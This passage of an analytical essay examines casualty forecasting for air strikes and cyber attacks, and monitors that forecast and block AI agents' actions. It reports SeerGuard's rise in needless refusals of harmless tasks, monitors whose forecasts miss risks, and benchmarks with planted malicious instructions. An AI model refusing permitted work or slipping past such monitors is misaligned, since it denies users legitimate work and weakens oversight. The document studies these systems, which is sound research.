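An estimate of zero is the most misleading. Even if planners find a weapon that would harm no civilians around the right target, a 5% chance of hitting the wrong one and causing 12 civilian casualties gives an expected 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 casualties per strike. A campaign of 1,000 such strikes, each with a forecast of zero, would cause about 600 civilian casualties.

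Some of the safeguards described earlier would miss this. In the 95% case, the chance of exceeding 1 casualty is exactly 5%, so the 95th percentile is still 1. But the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes is 12, and a monitor with a limit on that mean would detect the danger.

The 95% is hard to estimate. Positive identification requires "reasonable certainty", which has no numerical definition, and analysts who feel 95% sure may be right 80% of the time. An audit would give a better figure. Analysts could compare 400 random entries from a target database with recent images and other records, and count the mistakes. If they found 20, the error rate would be about 5%. They should also calculate separate rates for entries of different ages, because an entry checked last week is less likely to be wrong than one that hasn't been checked since 2016.

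A monitor cannot use an average from an audit to identify which records are wrong, but can use it to help decide where to focus effort. In the example, raising the chance of correct identification from 95% to 99% lowers expected casualties by 0.44. A weapon that halved the harm around a correctly identified target would lower them by 0.475. Checking the record again may therefore help nearly as much as changing the weapon, while a more precise blast model would produce neither reduction.

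### Official and independent counts

Individual disasters show that casualty forecasts can fail badly, but not how often. Death counts across many strikes give a rough idea, though official and independent counts differ enormously.

In 2017 *The New York Times Magazine* published a survey of strike sites in northern Iraq by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal. They visited nearly 150 sites after Islamic State had lost control of them, interviewed survivors and witnesses, and checked with the American-led coalition which strikes were its own. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they found no Islamic State target nearby. In those cases, the coalition seems more likely to have misidentified the target than to have misjudged the effects of the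 blast.

The survey covered places where people lived, so one in five may be too high for all coalition strikes, many of which hit open country. But that alone cannot explain a gap as large as 31 times. The coalition relied largely on what it could see from the air. As Lewis told PBS, a force that bombs a building does not know beforehand who is inside and cannot see afterwards what happened to them. Troops in Afghanistan had sometimes gone to the scene to investigate, but the coalition had few or no troops to send in Iraq and Syria.

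Forecasters would use the official count to correct their forecasts. If it misses most of the dead, low forecasts will appear accurate in a calibration study. Just Security calls this a vicious cycle, but also notes that independent estimates can be too high.

The gap was at least as large in Somalia. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had acknowledged two civilian deaths there by early 2020, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars gathers reports from many sources, especially Somali news outlets and social media, and records a minimum and a maximum when they conflict. Amnesty International relied on interviews and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. Its researchers could investigate only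 part of one region and did not choose the strikes at random, so the average of 2.8 deaths per strike cannot be used to estimate a total for the country.

AFRICOM rejected Amnesty's findings in 2019. It said that the armed group al-Shabaab benefits from allegations of civilian casualties, uses old or doctored footage, and has coerced local people into making false claims (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). These problems make it hard to count casualties from a distance, but official classifications can be just as hard to verify. The Intercept (2019) described a case in which the military classed a dead person as a terrorist without explaining why, although it apparently had not linked that person to al-Shabaab. If officials can reclassify the dead in this way, their counts can never disprove a forecast of zero civilian casualties.

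### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published in November 2026, uses these records to compare civilian harm in Somalia before and after US forces there began using Project Maven's image-recognition software. It takes the starting date, December 2017, from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Civilian harm increased after that date, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

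The finding counts against the claim that the early version of Maven made strikes obviously safer. If the software had prevented most civilian deaths, a large drop should have followed. The finding is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time.

In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities", which loosened the rules for US strikes. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could generally target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States, but after the change they could kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. A looser definition of a target would probably increase civilian harm with or without AI.

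The number of strikes also rose, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018, which by itself would raise deaths by about a third. Deaths per strike is therefore a fairer measure, but the number of strikes is uncertain. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism*, a 2023 analysis of Airwars data, lists 329 likely American strikes in Somalia, of which AFRICOM had claimed only 245.

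A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military could do this, but the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so outside researchers might instead test whether harm rose more in Somalia than in a war without the software. They could not use Iraq or Syria for that comparison, because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia.

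Official figures would not help much either. The Pentagon reported no civilian deaths from its activities in Somalia in 2017, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019). No technology could have shown an improvement on a reported count of zero.

### Which errors better technology could reduce

Lewis has argued for years that AI can lower civilian harm, and the case is still reasonable. In the 2018 article, Lewis proposed using machine learning, including Project Maven, to improve collateral damage estimates and anticipate where civilians would be. Lewis also argued that militaries put most of their effort into identifying fighters and much less into understanding where civilians are and how they live. On this view, much of the problem is that nobody has used the sensors and software to learn about civilians.

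The article mentions Gorgon Stare, a sensor system that watches a wide area. It could record people entering a house over several days, and software could review far more of the video than analysts have time to watch. This would help most when forecasters can't see the people inside or rely on crude population models, because a count of arrivals at one house is better than an average for the district. It would help less in bad weather, or if families had moved in before the surveillance began.

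Better sensors alone would probably not have helped at Minab, since images from 2018 already showed a playground, enough to tell that the site was a school. The US needed to connect the analyst's remarks to the targeting database and to stop anyone from using a record that nobody had checked for years. AI could still help by comparing thousands of old entries with newer images, maps and websites. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies.

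These checks could have been in place before the war, and they are a good reason to use AI in the monitor as well as in the system that proposes targets. They work best if the monitor uses records that the targeting system did not.

Better detection can also lead to more harm when a force uses it only to find things to attack. Shabibi describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, the survivor, says he and the two friends with him were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

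If Barakat's account is right, the software found a vehicle, as its developers had trained it to do, but could not determine why three men were driving past a raid at night. A monitor would have needed a forecast of who was inside, with a range that reflected the uncertainty, in the seconds or minutes the commander had to decide.

A force can use the time that faster software saves to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. If AI halved the civilian harm per strike but the force carried out three times as many strikes, total harm would rise by 50%. However, a faster campaign may end a war sooner, and a comparison of harm per strike would miss that benefit.

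Armed forces could settle much of this argument with records they already have. They could give an AI model only the information that planners had before several hundred past strikes, including both disasters such as Mosul and Minab and strikes that went as expected, and ask it to forecast the casualties from each. The test needs the ordinary strikes because a model that predicted many deaths every time would be right about Mosul without being able to distinguish it from an ordinary strike.

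## Forecasting the effects of actions on computers and networks

The effects of an attack on a computer are harder to forecast than those of an air strike. A bomb's effects weaken with distance, so an analyst can draw a boundary around the target and look for civilians inside it. A command sent to a computer can affect anything connected to that computer, so it may shut down a port on another continent without affecting the clinic across the street. The US procedure for collateral damage estimation excludes non-kinetic means such as cyberattacks, and the published alternatives have no measured record of accuracy.

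In 2008 the Pentagon took down an online forum that extremists in Iraq were using, and accidentally caused internet outages in Saudi Arabia and Texas. Romanosky and Goldman (2016), in *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?*, use this case to ask whether anyone could have predicted the outages. Because people design digital systems, an analyst could in theory work out exactly how they interact, but would first have to map the network and its dependencies. Romanosky and Goldman question whether planners would have the resources for that much intelligence work for most attacks.

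### Why small errors can become large ones

The worst case for a forecaster is code that copies itself. If each infected machine infects R others on average, the expected total from one infection is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R), provided R is less than 1

An R of 0.9 gives 10 infected machines, and an R of 0.99 gives 100. An analyst who underestimates R by about a tenth could underestimate the spread tenfold. A similar underestimate of a blast radius would make the estimated area at risk only about a fifth too small. If R is above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable machines.

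Code that stays on one machine can also do unexpected harm. Suppose an agent shuts down a server that runs an enemy's radar, and the same server checks passwords for a water company. If the monitor's data doesn't include the water company, it will forecast no civilian harm, and nothing in the data will suggest that anything is missing. An analyst looking at a satellite image can at least see a building next to the target, even if nobody knows who is inside. Networks also change faster than buildings. A hospital can move its records to a new data centre over a weekend, which would make a network map from the previous Friday wrong.

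Cyber attacks have one advantage over bombs in that the attacker can sometimes undo their effects. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025), a review of 74 papers, describes the idea of encrypting the target's data, as ransomware does, and keeping the key so that the attacker can unlock any civilian systems hit by mistake.

A monitor that relied on an agent's promise to unlock machines later would have to forecast how long the damage would last as well as how far it would spread. If the agent locked a hospital's records for six hours, a patient could die before the data was restored. The agent might also lose its connection to the machines and be unable to unlock them. The monitor should count an effect as reversible only if people have tested the recovery on similar systems and someone other than the agent holds the key.

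### NotPetya and Stuxnet

On June 27, 2017, hackers released malware called NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya spread by itself from each infected computer to others on the same network, using flaws in Windows and passwords it collected. It encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no working way to get their data back.

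Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc, and their internal networks extended to other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

A forecast of NotPetya's effects based on a list of M.E.Doc's customers would have included mostly businesses in Ukraine. To predict the harm to Maersk, an analyst would also have needed to know that malware on a computer in one office could spread to the rest of the company. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers failed to foresee this harm or didn't care. NotPetya therefore shows how far an attack can spread, but it is weaker evidence of how badly a careful forecaster would do.

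Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, spread by copying itself between computers. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and sabotaged machinery only if it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. Its developers also set a date after which it would stop spreading. It still reached tens of thousands of computers, many of them outside Iran, but almost none of these infections caused physical damage.

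For code that spreads between machines, a monitor needs separate forecasts of where the code will go and what it will do on each machine it reaches. Stuxnet's developers controlled its effects on each machine much better than its spread.

Even when a copy damages nothing, the system's owner has to find and remove it, and other attackers can learn from it. Larsson lists the costs of clean-up, analysis and newly exposed software flaws among the kinds of collateral damage that researchers have proposed. The review also gives the WannaCry ransomware as an example of harm from reused attack technology. It would be hard for a monitor that forecasts one action at a time to account for what strangers might build from the code a year later.

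The political scientist Joshua Rovner used Stuxnet to argue that officials "need not be deterred by the fear of extensive and lasting collateral damage". *When the world's at stake*, a reply in War on the Rocks, objected that most cyber operations are hidden, so the available data can mislead. The objection is reasonable, since researchers can't count the side effects of operations they don't know about.

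A monitor may not need to forecast the effects of some self-copying code. The Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* argues that a self-replicating virus that can reach civilian systems at random is inherently unlawful because nobody can predict or control its effects. A monitor could therefore refuse code that copies itself without limits, as it would refuse a target on a no-strike list. This rule would have stopped NotPetya. Stuxnet is a harder case because it spread widely but was built to damage only specific systems.

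### Proposals for estimating cyber collateral damage

Romanosky and Goldman set out to adapt the five questions the US military asks before a physical strike. They found that defining damage was the most important problem. The existing method covers physical harm, but many cyber attacks delete or alter data without physically damaging anything. In *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (2017), they argue that unintended effects on data alone can count as collateral damage.

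A forecast of harm depends on which effects count as harm. If an agent's action would accidentally erase a bank's customer records, a monitor that counted only injuries and broken equipment would correctly forecast no harm. Larsson reports that legal scholars generally agree that a cyber operation is an "attack" if it causes death, injury or tangible damage to property. A monitor that also counted lost data would be stricter than the law as many scholars read it, but a commander may set a stricter limit.

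Larsson calls the unclassified research on estimating this damage "scant". One proposal adapts a US list of questions for planners to consider before attacking. Others rate an operation's effects by how long they would last, how far they would reach and which parts of a network they would touch. *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* adds "military disadvantage" to the usual categories of military advantage and collateral damage. For example, an attack on a network that both sides use might cut off the attacker's own spies.

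These methods would help planners avoid overlooking something important. But a rating of "medium" is hard to check against what happens later, so it would be difficult to tell whether the raters were accurate.

More recently, *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposed a way to assess collateral damage from attacks on an enemy's AI systems, using categories, relationships and rules that software can apply. The categories cover the target's data and components, the method of attack, the civilian systems connected to the target, and the severity, likelihood, duration and reach of any harm.

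In an invented case used to demonstrate the model, a state plans to use malware against an AI system that advises enemy commanders. The system shares computing infrastructure with civilian emergency services and data infrastructure with hospitals. One rule flags a risk of collateral damage because the target's data quality score is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, which suggests that the target does not reliably separate civilian and military data. Another rule requires planners to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". The probability in this case is 0.81, so the model requires a measure such as delaying the malware until the civilian systems can be temporarily disconnected.

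An officer can see exactly which values triggered each rule, which is a strength. However, the 0.81 is an input to the demonstration, and working out that number for a real network is the hard part. The attacker would also need some way to learn the quality of the enemy's data and to disconnect the enemy's emergency services. The fixed thresholds could also cause trouble, because a severe harm with a probability of 0.74 would not trigger the second rule, however many hospitals it affected.

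*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), by the same researchers, simulates a decision about a combined cyber and air attack in an imagined coastal city where military and civilian services share infrastructure. A cyber attack would disable the servers controlling the enemy's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft could enter. It might also cut civilian fibre-optic connections, interrupting hospital monitoring links and the control of shipping. A human operator and an AI system judge together whether the expected harm is proportionate.

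The simulation tracks six quantities on numerical scales, including the operator's trust in the AI, how well the two share an understanding of the situation, and how much authority the AI has. One equation sets how quickly that authority changes:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

The starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 give a result of 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to rise. Later, the operator's trust collapses and the AI loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the mission window, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team should delay, abort or replan the attack.

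We can learn little about fibre outages from this result. In the simulation, military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so the score falls sharply when the operator stops trusting the AI. In law, military advantage is what the commander anticipates gaining from the attack, and an officer's distrust of the AI doesn't make disabling an air-defence network less useful. Maathuis and Cools recommend adding a proper estimator of collateral damage. A single score also has to put advantage and harm on the same scale, but Larsson quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's warning that they "have no common denominator".

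### Monitors that predict the next screen

The closest measured evidence comes from civilian agents that operate a computer or phone by clicking, typing and running commands. Some monitors for these agents use a world model, an effect model that predicts the next state of an agent's surroundings from the current state and an action. World models are usually learned from data.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model as the world model. Before each action, the model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, its most recent steps and a list of safety policies. It then predicts in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an irreversible problem. It also lists any policies that these outcomes would break. A fixed rule converts the list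 into a risk score. If the score is too high, the monitor blocks the action and explains the problem, and the agent revises its action and its plan.

The motivating example is an agent that has to get a Python project running and does so by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project works, but other services on the computer break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. A monitor that looked only at the current screen would probably allow the change because it fixes the immediate problem.

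Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a "reactive" monitor that checks actions against policies without forecasting their later effects. They used OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks in which attackers have planted malicious instructions.

| Result (% of tasks) | No monitor | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the policies | 87.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
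| OS-Harm: completed | 22.0 | 24.0 | 35.0 |
| WASP: followed the policies | 54.8 | 92.9 | 97.6 |
| WASP: completed | 63.1 | 76.2 | 97.6 |

Better forecasts probably explain only part of SafePred's lead. In a separate test, SafePred correctly labelled 90.6% of single actions as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. The advice SafePred gives after blocking an action seems to matter more. When the researchers removed the part that revises the agent's plan, the agent completed only 20.5% of the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, slightly fewer than with no monitor. Those tasks are also a weak test of long-range forecasting, because the agent followed the policies in 93.2% of them without any monitor.

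SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. At that rate, the earlier example of a campaign with 9,990 proper actions would produce about 450 false alarms, whereas a monitor could raise only about nine and still be useful.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller world model trained for phones. The model first screens the user's instruction, then predicts in words the result of each tap or swipe and labels it safe or unsafe. The researchers tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, and combined unsafe completions and needless refusals into a risk score. With the heaviest weight on safety, SeerGuard cut this score from 0.301 to 0.145 for an agent based on GPT-5.1.

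The combined score obscures a large increase in refusals of low-risk tasks. The scores at different weights imply that GPT-5.1 went from completing about 37% of the high-risk tasks to about 13%, but also from refusing about 1% of the low-risk tasks to about 22%. An armed force might accept that trade-off for an agent that can destroy things, but its operators would look for ways around a monitor that stopped a fifth of their harmless work.

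SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and 50% for guessing. In a test on recorded phone sessions, its precision and recall imply that it caught 81 of 102 unsafe sessions but also flagged 41 of 102 safe ones. A related model, trained to predict screens but without the extra safety data, was worse at detecting unsafe sessions than the general-purpose model it came from, so learning to predict outcomes evidently does not teach a model which ones are harmful.

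A monitor that judges single actions fairly well may also do little to make a whole task safer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks, each with a tempting unsafe shortcut. The best monitor they tested judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but it only reduced the number of tasks the agent completed unsafely from 17 to 15.

### Forecasts that advise and forecasts that block

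*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It separates three things that earlier studies had measured together: how much control a forecast has over the agent, how accurate the forecast is, and whether the agent uses its information.

Each agent worked in three conditions. In the first, it had no forecast. In the second, it could ask a world model for advice but was free to ignore it. In the third, a monitor checked eligible actions, blocked those the world model rated too risky, and checked each revised action again. The agent and the world model normally used the same language model. The agents did household tasks in a simulation, and office-style digital work with limits on which tools and information they could use.

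The table gives the results for digital work. Both measures are scores from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

| Agent's model | Safety: none / advice / blocking | Task completion: none / advice / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
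| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four models, but GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less work as a result. Advice made two models safer and two less safe. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs with no forecast, so Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 2.7 points from blocking isn't much larger than the normal variation.

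The household results were less encouraging. With blocking, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. These figures are noisy too. GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, but the forecasts can't have caused that drop, because the agent never asked for advice in the household tasks and so never saw a forecast.

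Blocking used about three times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) as advice. On digital work, the average task used about 135,000 tokens with no forecast, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with blocking. On household tasks, the figures were about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000. More efficient world models could reduce the computation required.

#### How often the forecasts missed a risk

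Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as forecasters on recordings of past tasks. Many had high overall accuracy but low recall, the share of risky actions that a model identifies. This can easily happen when most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only three of them, with no false alarms, it is 93% accurate but misses seven risky actions.

The researchers also asked for forecasts further ahead, up to the sixth action in digital work and the third in household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. Several models' recall fell sharply after the first action, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' surroundings, lost comparatively little recall, and some models' recall rose again at later steps. Giving a model the full rules for the task could also improve its recall.

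Forecasting was difficult partly because the forecaster had to guess both what the agent would do next and what effects that action would have. Forecasting might be easier for a military monitor that could see the agent's whole plan and hold the agent to it, but an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one has no such plan.

#### What happened when the forecasts were wrong

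The researchers also corrupted the forecasts in the blocking condition. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. In a fifth, they reversed the whole forecast, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe actions appeared risky.

When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that safety gains need not come from the content of a forecast. That is a fair conclusion about the explanations, but the first four versions kept the world model's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the monitor still used a real forecast to block actions. The explanation seems to have helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. Gemini-3.7-Flash may have relied on it more,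 because both its scores fell when the researchers removed the explanation, garbled it or replaced it with unrelated text.

With reversed forecasts, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions were safe, so the reversed monitor probably blocked most of them, leaving the agent few chances to break a rule. Judging these monitors on safety alone would therefore favor the one with reversed forecasts.

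In a final version, the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gave the agent the actual result instead of a forecast. This raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made almost no difference for the other two models they tested. Knowing the immediate effect of each action was not enough to prevent violations over a whole task.

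A monitor can correctly block an action and later approve it while the hazard remains. In one household simulation, an agent proposed to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the monitor allowed it, even though the world model's output described the strip as still live. A monitor should require evidence that a hazard is gone before it approves an action it has already blocked.

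### What the civilian tests can tell a military developer

The case for letting the monitor block actions probably also applies to attacks on networks. On digital work, the agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of tasks. When they did, they usually changed their next action, but few of the changes made an unsafe action safe. An agent attacking a network should therefore not be able to choose whether to consult its monitor. Developers should also report safety and task completion together, and measure recall separately for immediate and delayed harm.

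The percentages from the civilian tests do not carry over to military networks. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about common phone apps and office software, but probably very little about a particular country's air-defence network. The enemy also has reason to hide its network's connections or plant false ones. In the civilian tests, the researchers counted only harm inside an environment they could inspect, whereas the Pentagon's 2008 operation caused outages in places with no obvious connection to its target.

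A definition of harm designed for civilian use is also wrong for monitoring military agents. In one of SeerGuard's training examples, a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon. The example labels the agent's click on the checkout button "unsafe" because it could spend money without authorisation, even though the user had asked for the purchase. A monitor that judged military actions in the same way would block approved attacks. It needs a list of the systems that a commander has agreed to damage, so that it can treat forecast harm to anything else as a possible violation.

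A military developer could get better evidence by building a replica of a regional network and hiding some dependencies in it, such as a hospital that uses the target's login server. The monitor would receive only what intelligence staff could realistically discover. Researchers would then let the agent attack the replica and count how many of the resulting failures the monitor had predicted, and how often its range of outcomes included the others. The test should also include harmless attacks, to measure false alarms.

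In a real operation, the agent could also start with a small, reversible action. It might disable one server for a minute while the monitor watched for unexpected failures elsewhere, and go further only if there were none. This test would reveal some dependencies that no map showed, but it would miss failures that take longer to appear. For example, a clinic that lost power might run on a backup battery for an hour before it failed. The test could also warn the enemy, so a commander would have to decide whether the extra information was worth losing surprise.

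## Checking forecasts against damage assessed after the action

When an agent disables one server for a minute, its monitor can check the forecast almost at once. Checking the forecast for an air strike may take weeks, and the harm to civilians inside a building may never be known. A monitor that relies on forecasts still needs these checks, because without them nobody can tell a good effect model from a bad one.

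### How US forces assess a strike

The US military assesses damage after an action through combat assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedure in *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2021), and an interim notice followed in 2024. The Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) still teaches the method.

Battle damage assessment (BDA) has three phases. Suppose a bomb hits the control building of an enemy radar station. In the first phase, analysts estimate the physical damage, such as a collapsed roof. In the second, they estimate the functional damage, meaning how well the station can still work and how long repairs would take. This can differ from what the physical damage suggests, since a station that has lost its roof may still be operating from a van, or a cut cable may have disabled one that looks untouched. In the third, they assess the wider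 target system, in this case the enemy's air defences, which may be as good as before if neighbouring radars cover the gap.

Analysts attach a confidence label to their findings. "Confirmed" means at least 95% confidence, "probable" means 50% to 94%, and "possible" means less than 50%. The label is separate from the severity of the damage, so analysts can report confirmed light damage or possible destruction.

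The middle label, "probable", covers a wide range of probabilities. If analysts mark 100 tanks as "probable" kills, the label is accurate whether 50 or 94 of them are wrecks. A monitor should therefore store the analyst's percentage along with the label.

Collateral damage assessment is a separate task, and the guidance calls for it whether or not planners predicted any harm. A monitor depends on that rule because analysts who checked only the strikes with high forecasts could find forecasts that were too high, but would miss strikes that killed civilians despite a forecast of zero.

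### Scoring the forecasts

A monitor would log each forecast before the action, score it against the damage assessment afterward, and use the scores to correct the effect model. The log should hold the full range of predicted outcomes, the data behind them and the version of the model. It should also describe the action as the agent carried it out, which may differ from the action forecast. If a crew forecasts 12 casualties for a strike at noon but waits until midnight and hurts nobody, the forecast for noon may still have been right. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

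In an invented example, the monitor forecast the chance that each of 1,000 strikes would harm at least one civilian, and investigators later established what happened.

| Forecast chance of harm | Strikes | Harmful strikes expected | Harmful strikes found | Share found harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 18 | 3% |
| 5% | 250 | 12.5 | 25 | 10% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 24 | 24% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 20 | 40% |

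The low forecasts were much too low. If the strikes were independent, chance would almost never produce 18 harmful strikes where the forecasts implied 6. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. A sensible correction would raise forecasts of 1% to about 3% and forecasts of 5% to about 10%, and leave the others unchanged. Evaluators would then test the new figures on strikes that were not used to make the correction.

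Forecasters often sum up their accuracy in a single number, the Brier score. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the strike harms nobody and 0.9025 if it harms someone. The 1,000 forecasts in the table average 0.0717. Forecasting the overall rate of 8.7% for every strike would average 0.0794, so the model's forecasts contain some information about which strikes are dangerous.

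But the Brier score is barely affected by the model's main fault. Correcting the first two rows improves it by only about 1%, to 0.0709, even though the correction triples the forecast for 600 strikes. When a strike harms someone, the penalty is 0.98 for a forecast of 1% and 0.94 for a forecast of 3%. A logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts better, with penalties of 4.6 and 3.5. Whichever score is used, a military developer should look at the whole table, because a monitor's limits may fall in the range where the low forecasts are wrong.

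Rare disasters also take a long time to show up. If a type of strike harms civilians 1% of the time, there is still a 5% chance that 300 such strikes in a row will harm nobody. A campaign on the scale of the 2026 Iran war would supply enough strikes, but by the time analysts had assessed them, the population might have moved and the enemy might have changed its habits.

A casualty forecast combines several estimates: what the target is, where the weapon will land, how the building will withstand it, and how many people are inside. The monitor should score these separately. Analysts can often measure a crater's distance from the aim point and see whether a wall fell, but they usually have much worse evidence about the people. A model could therefore become very good at predicting damage to buildings without improving its casualty figures.

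### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a monitor blocks an action, there is no outcome to test its decision against. Suppose it blocks every strike with a forecast above 30%. The last row of the table would then be empty. If the true rate for those strikes were only 5%, the monitor would keep blocking them, because the record would contain no outcomes that showed the error.

A bank can test its lending rules by approving a few random loans that it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. No armed force could decently do the same with strikes that it expected to kill civilians. Officers will sometimes override the monitor, and those strikes do have outcomes to check. But officers presumably override it when they know something reassuring about the target, so the results would make the blocked strikes look safer than they would have been.

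Watching the target after a strike is blocked can partly check the monitor's forecast. For example, the monitor might block a night strike on a workshop because families may be sheltering there. If drone footage shows 12 people walking out in the morning, the prediction about who was inside was right. If no one is seen there for three days, it was probably wrong. This does not test the forecast of the blast's effects, but the number of people inside is usually less certain. For attacks on networks, developers could run the blocked command on a replica of the network.

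Missing outcomes are a problem for approved strikes too, because deaths indoors are hard to see from the air. In the second row of the table, the model forecast 5% and the true rate was 10%. If analysts had found only half of the harmful strikes, they would have recorded 12 or 13 out of 250, or about 5%, and the forecast would have looked accurate.

The standard of proof has a similar effect. The Department of Defense's report on civilian casualties in 2024 counted only cases in which the department could conclude that civilian casualties were "more likely than not". This rule is reasonable for deciding whether to acknowledge a particular death, but poor for scoring forecasts. If ten strikes each have a 40% chance of having killed a civilian, about four of them probably did, but the official count is zero. For scoring, each strike should count as 0.4.

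Random checks on the ground could show how much harm the aerial assessments miss. Suppose analysts find harm in 87 of 1,000 strikes and mark the other 913 harmless. Investigators then visit the sites of 100 of the 913, chosen at random, and find that civilians were hurt at 5. That suggests about 46 undiscovered cases and raises the estimated rate of harmful strikes from 8.7% to about 13%. Investigators need access to the sites, or at least telephone contact with residents, and they should go soon, before witnesses scatter and owners clear the rubble.

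Besides shrinking its civilian harm teams, the US military has cut back the record-keeping their work requires. In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported that parts of the department had stopped funding the data platform for its civilian harm programme. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The platform was the closest thing the department had to a place for storing comparisons between forecasts and outcomes, which a monitor would need.

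The side under attack can also corrupt the evidence by hiding its losses to seem strong, or by exaggerating them so that the attacker stops. The encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment* describes how, after Argentine aircraft attacked British ships at Bluff Cove in the 1982 Falklands War, the British military misled the media into reporting 400 to 900 killed and wounded, when fewer than 50 people had died. This apparently contributed to the weak Argentine resistance at Port Stanley. A monitor that took its outcomes from news reports would have overestimated the deadliness of such attacks many times over. An enemy that knew how the monitor learned could deliberately mislead it, for example by parking wrecks beside a strike site.

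### What reviews of the Gulf War found

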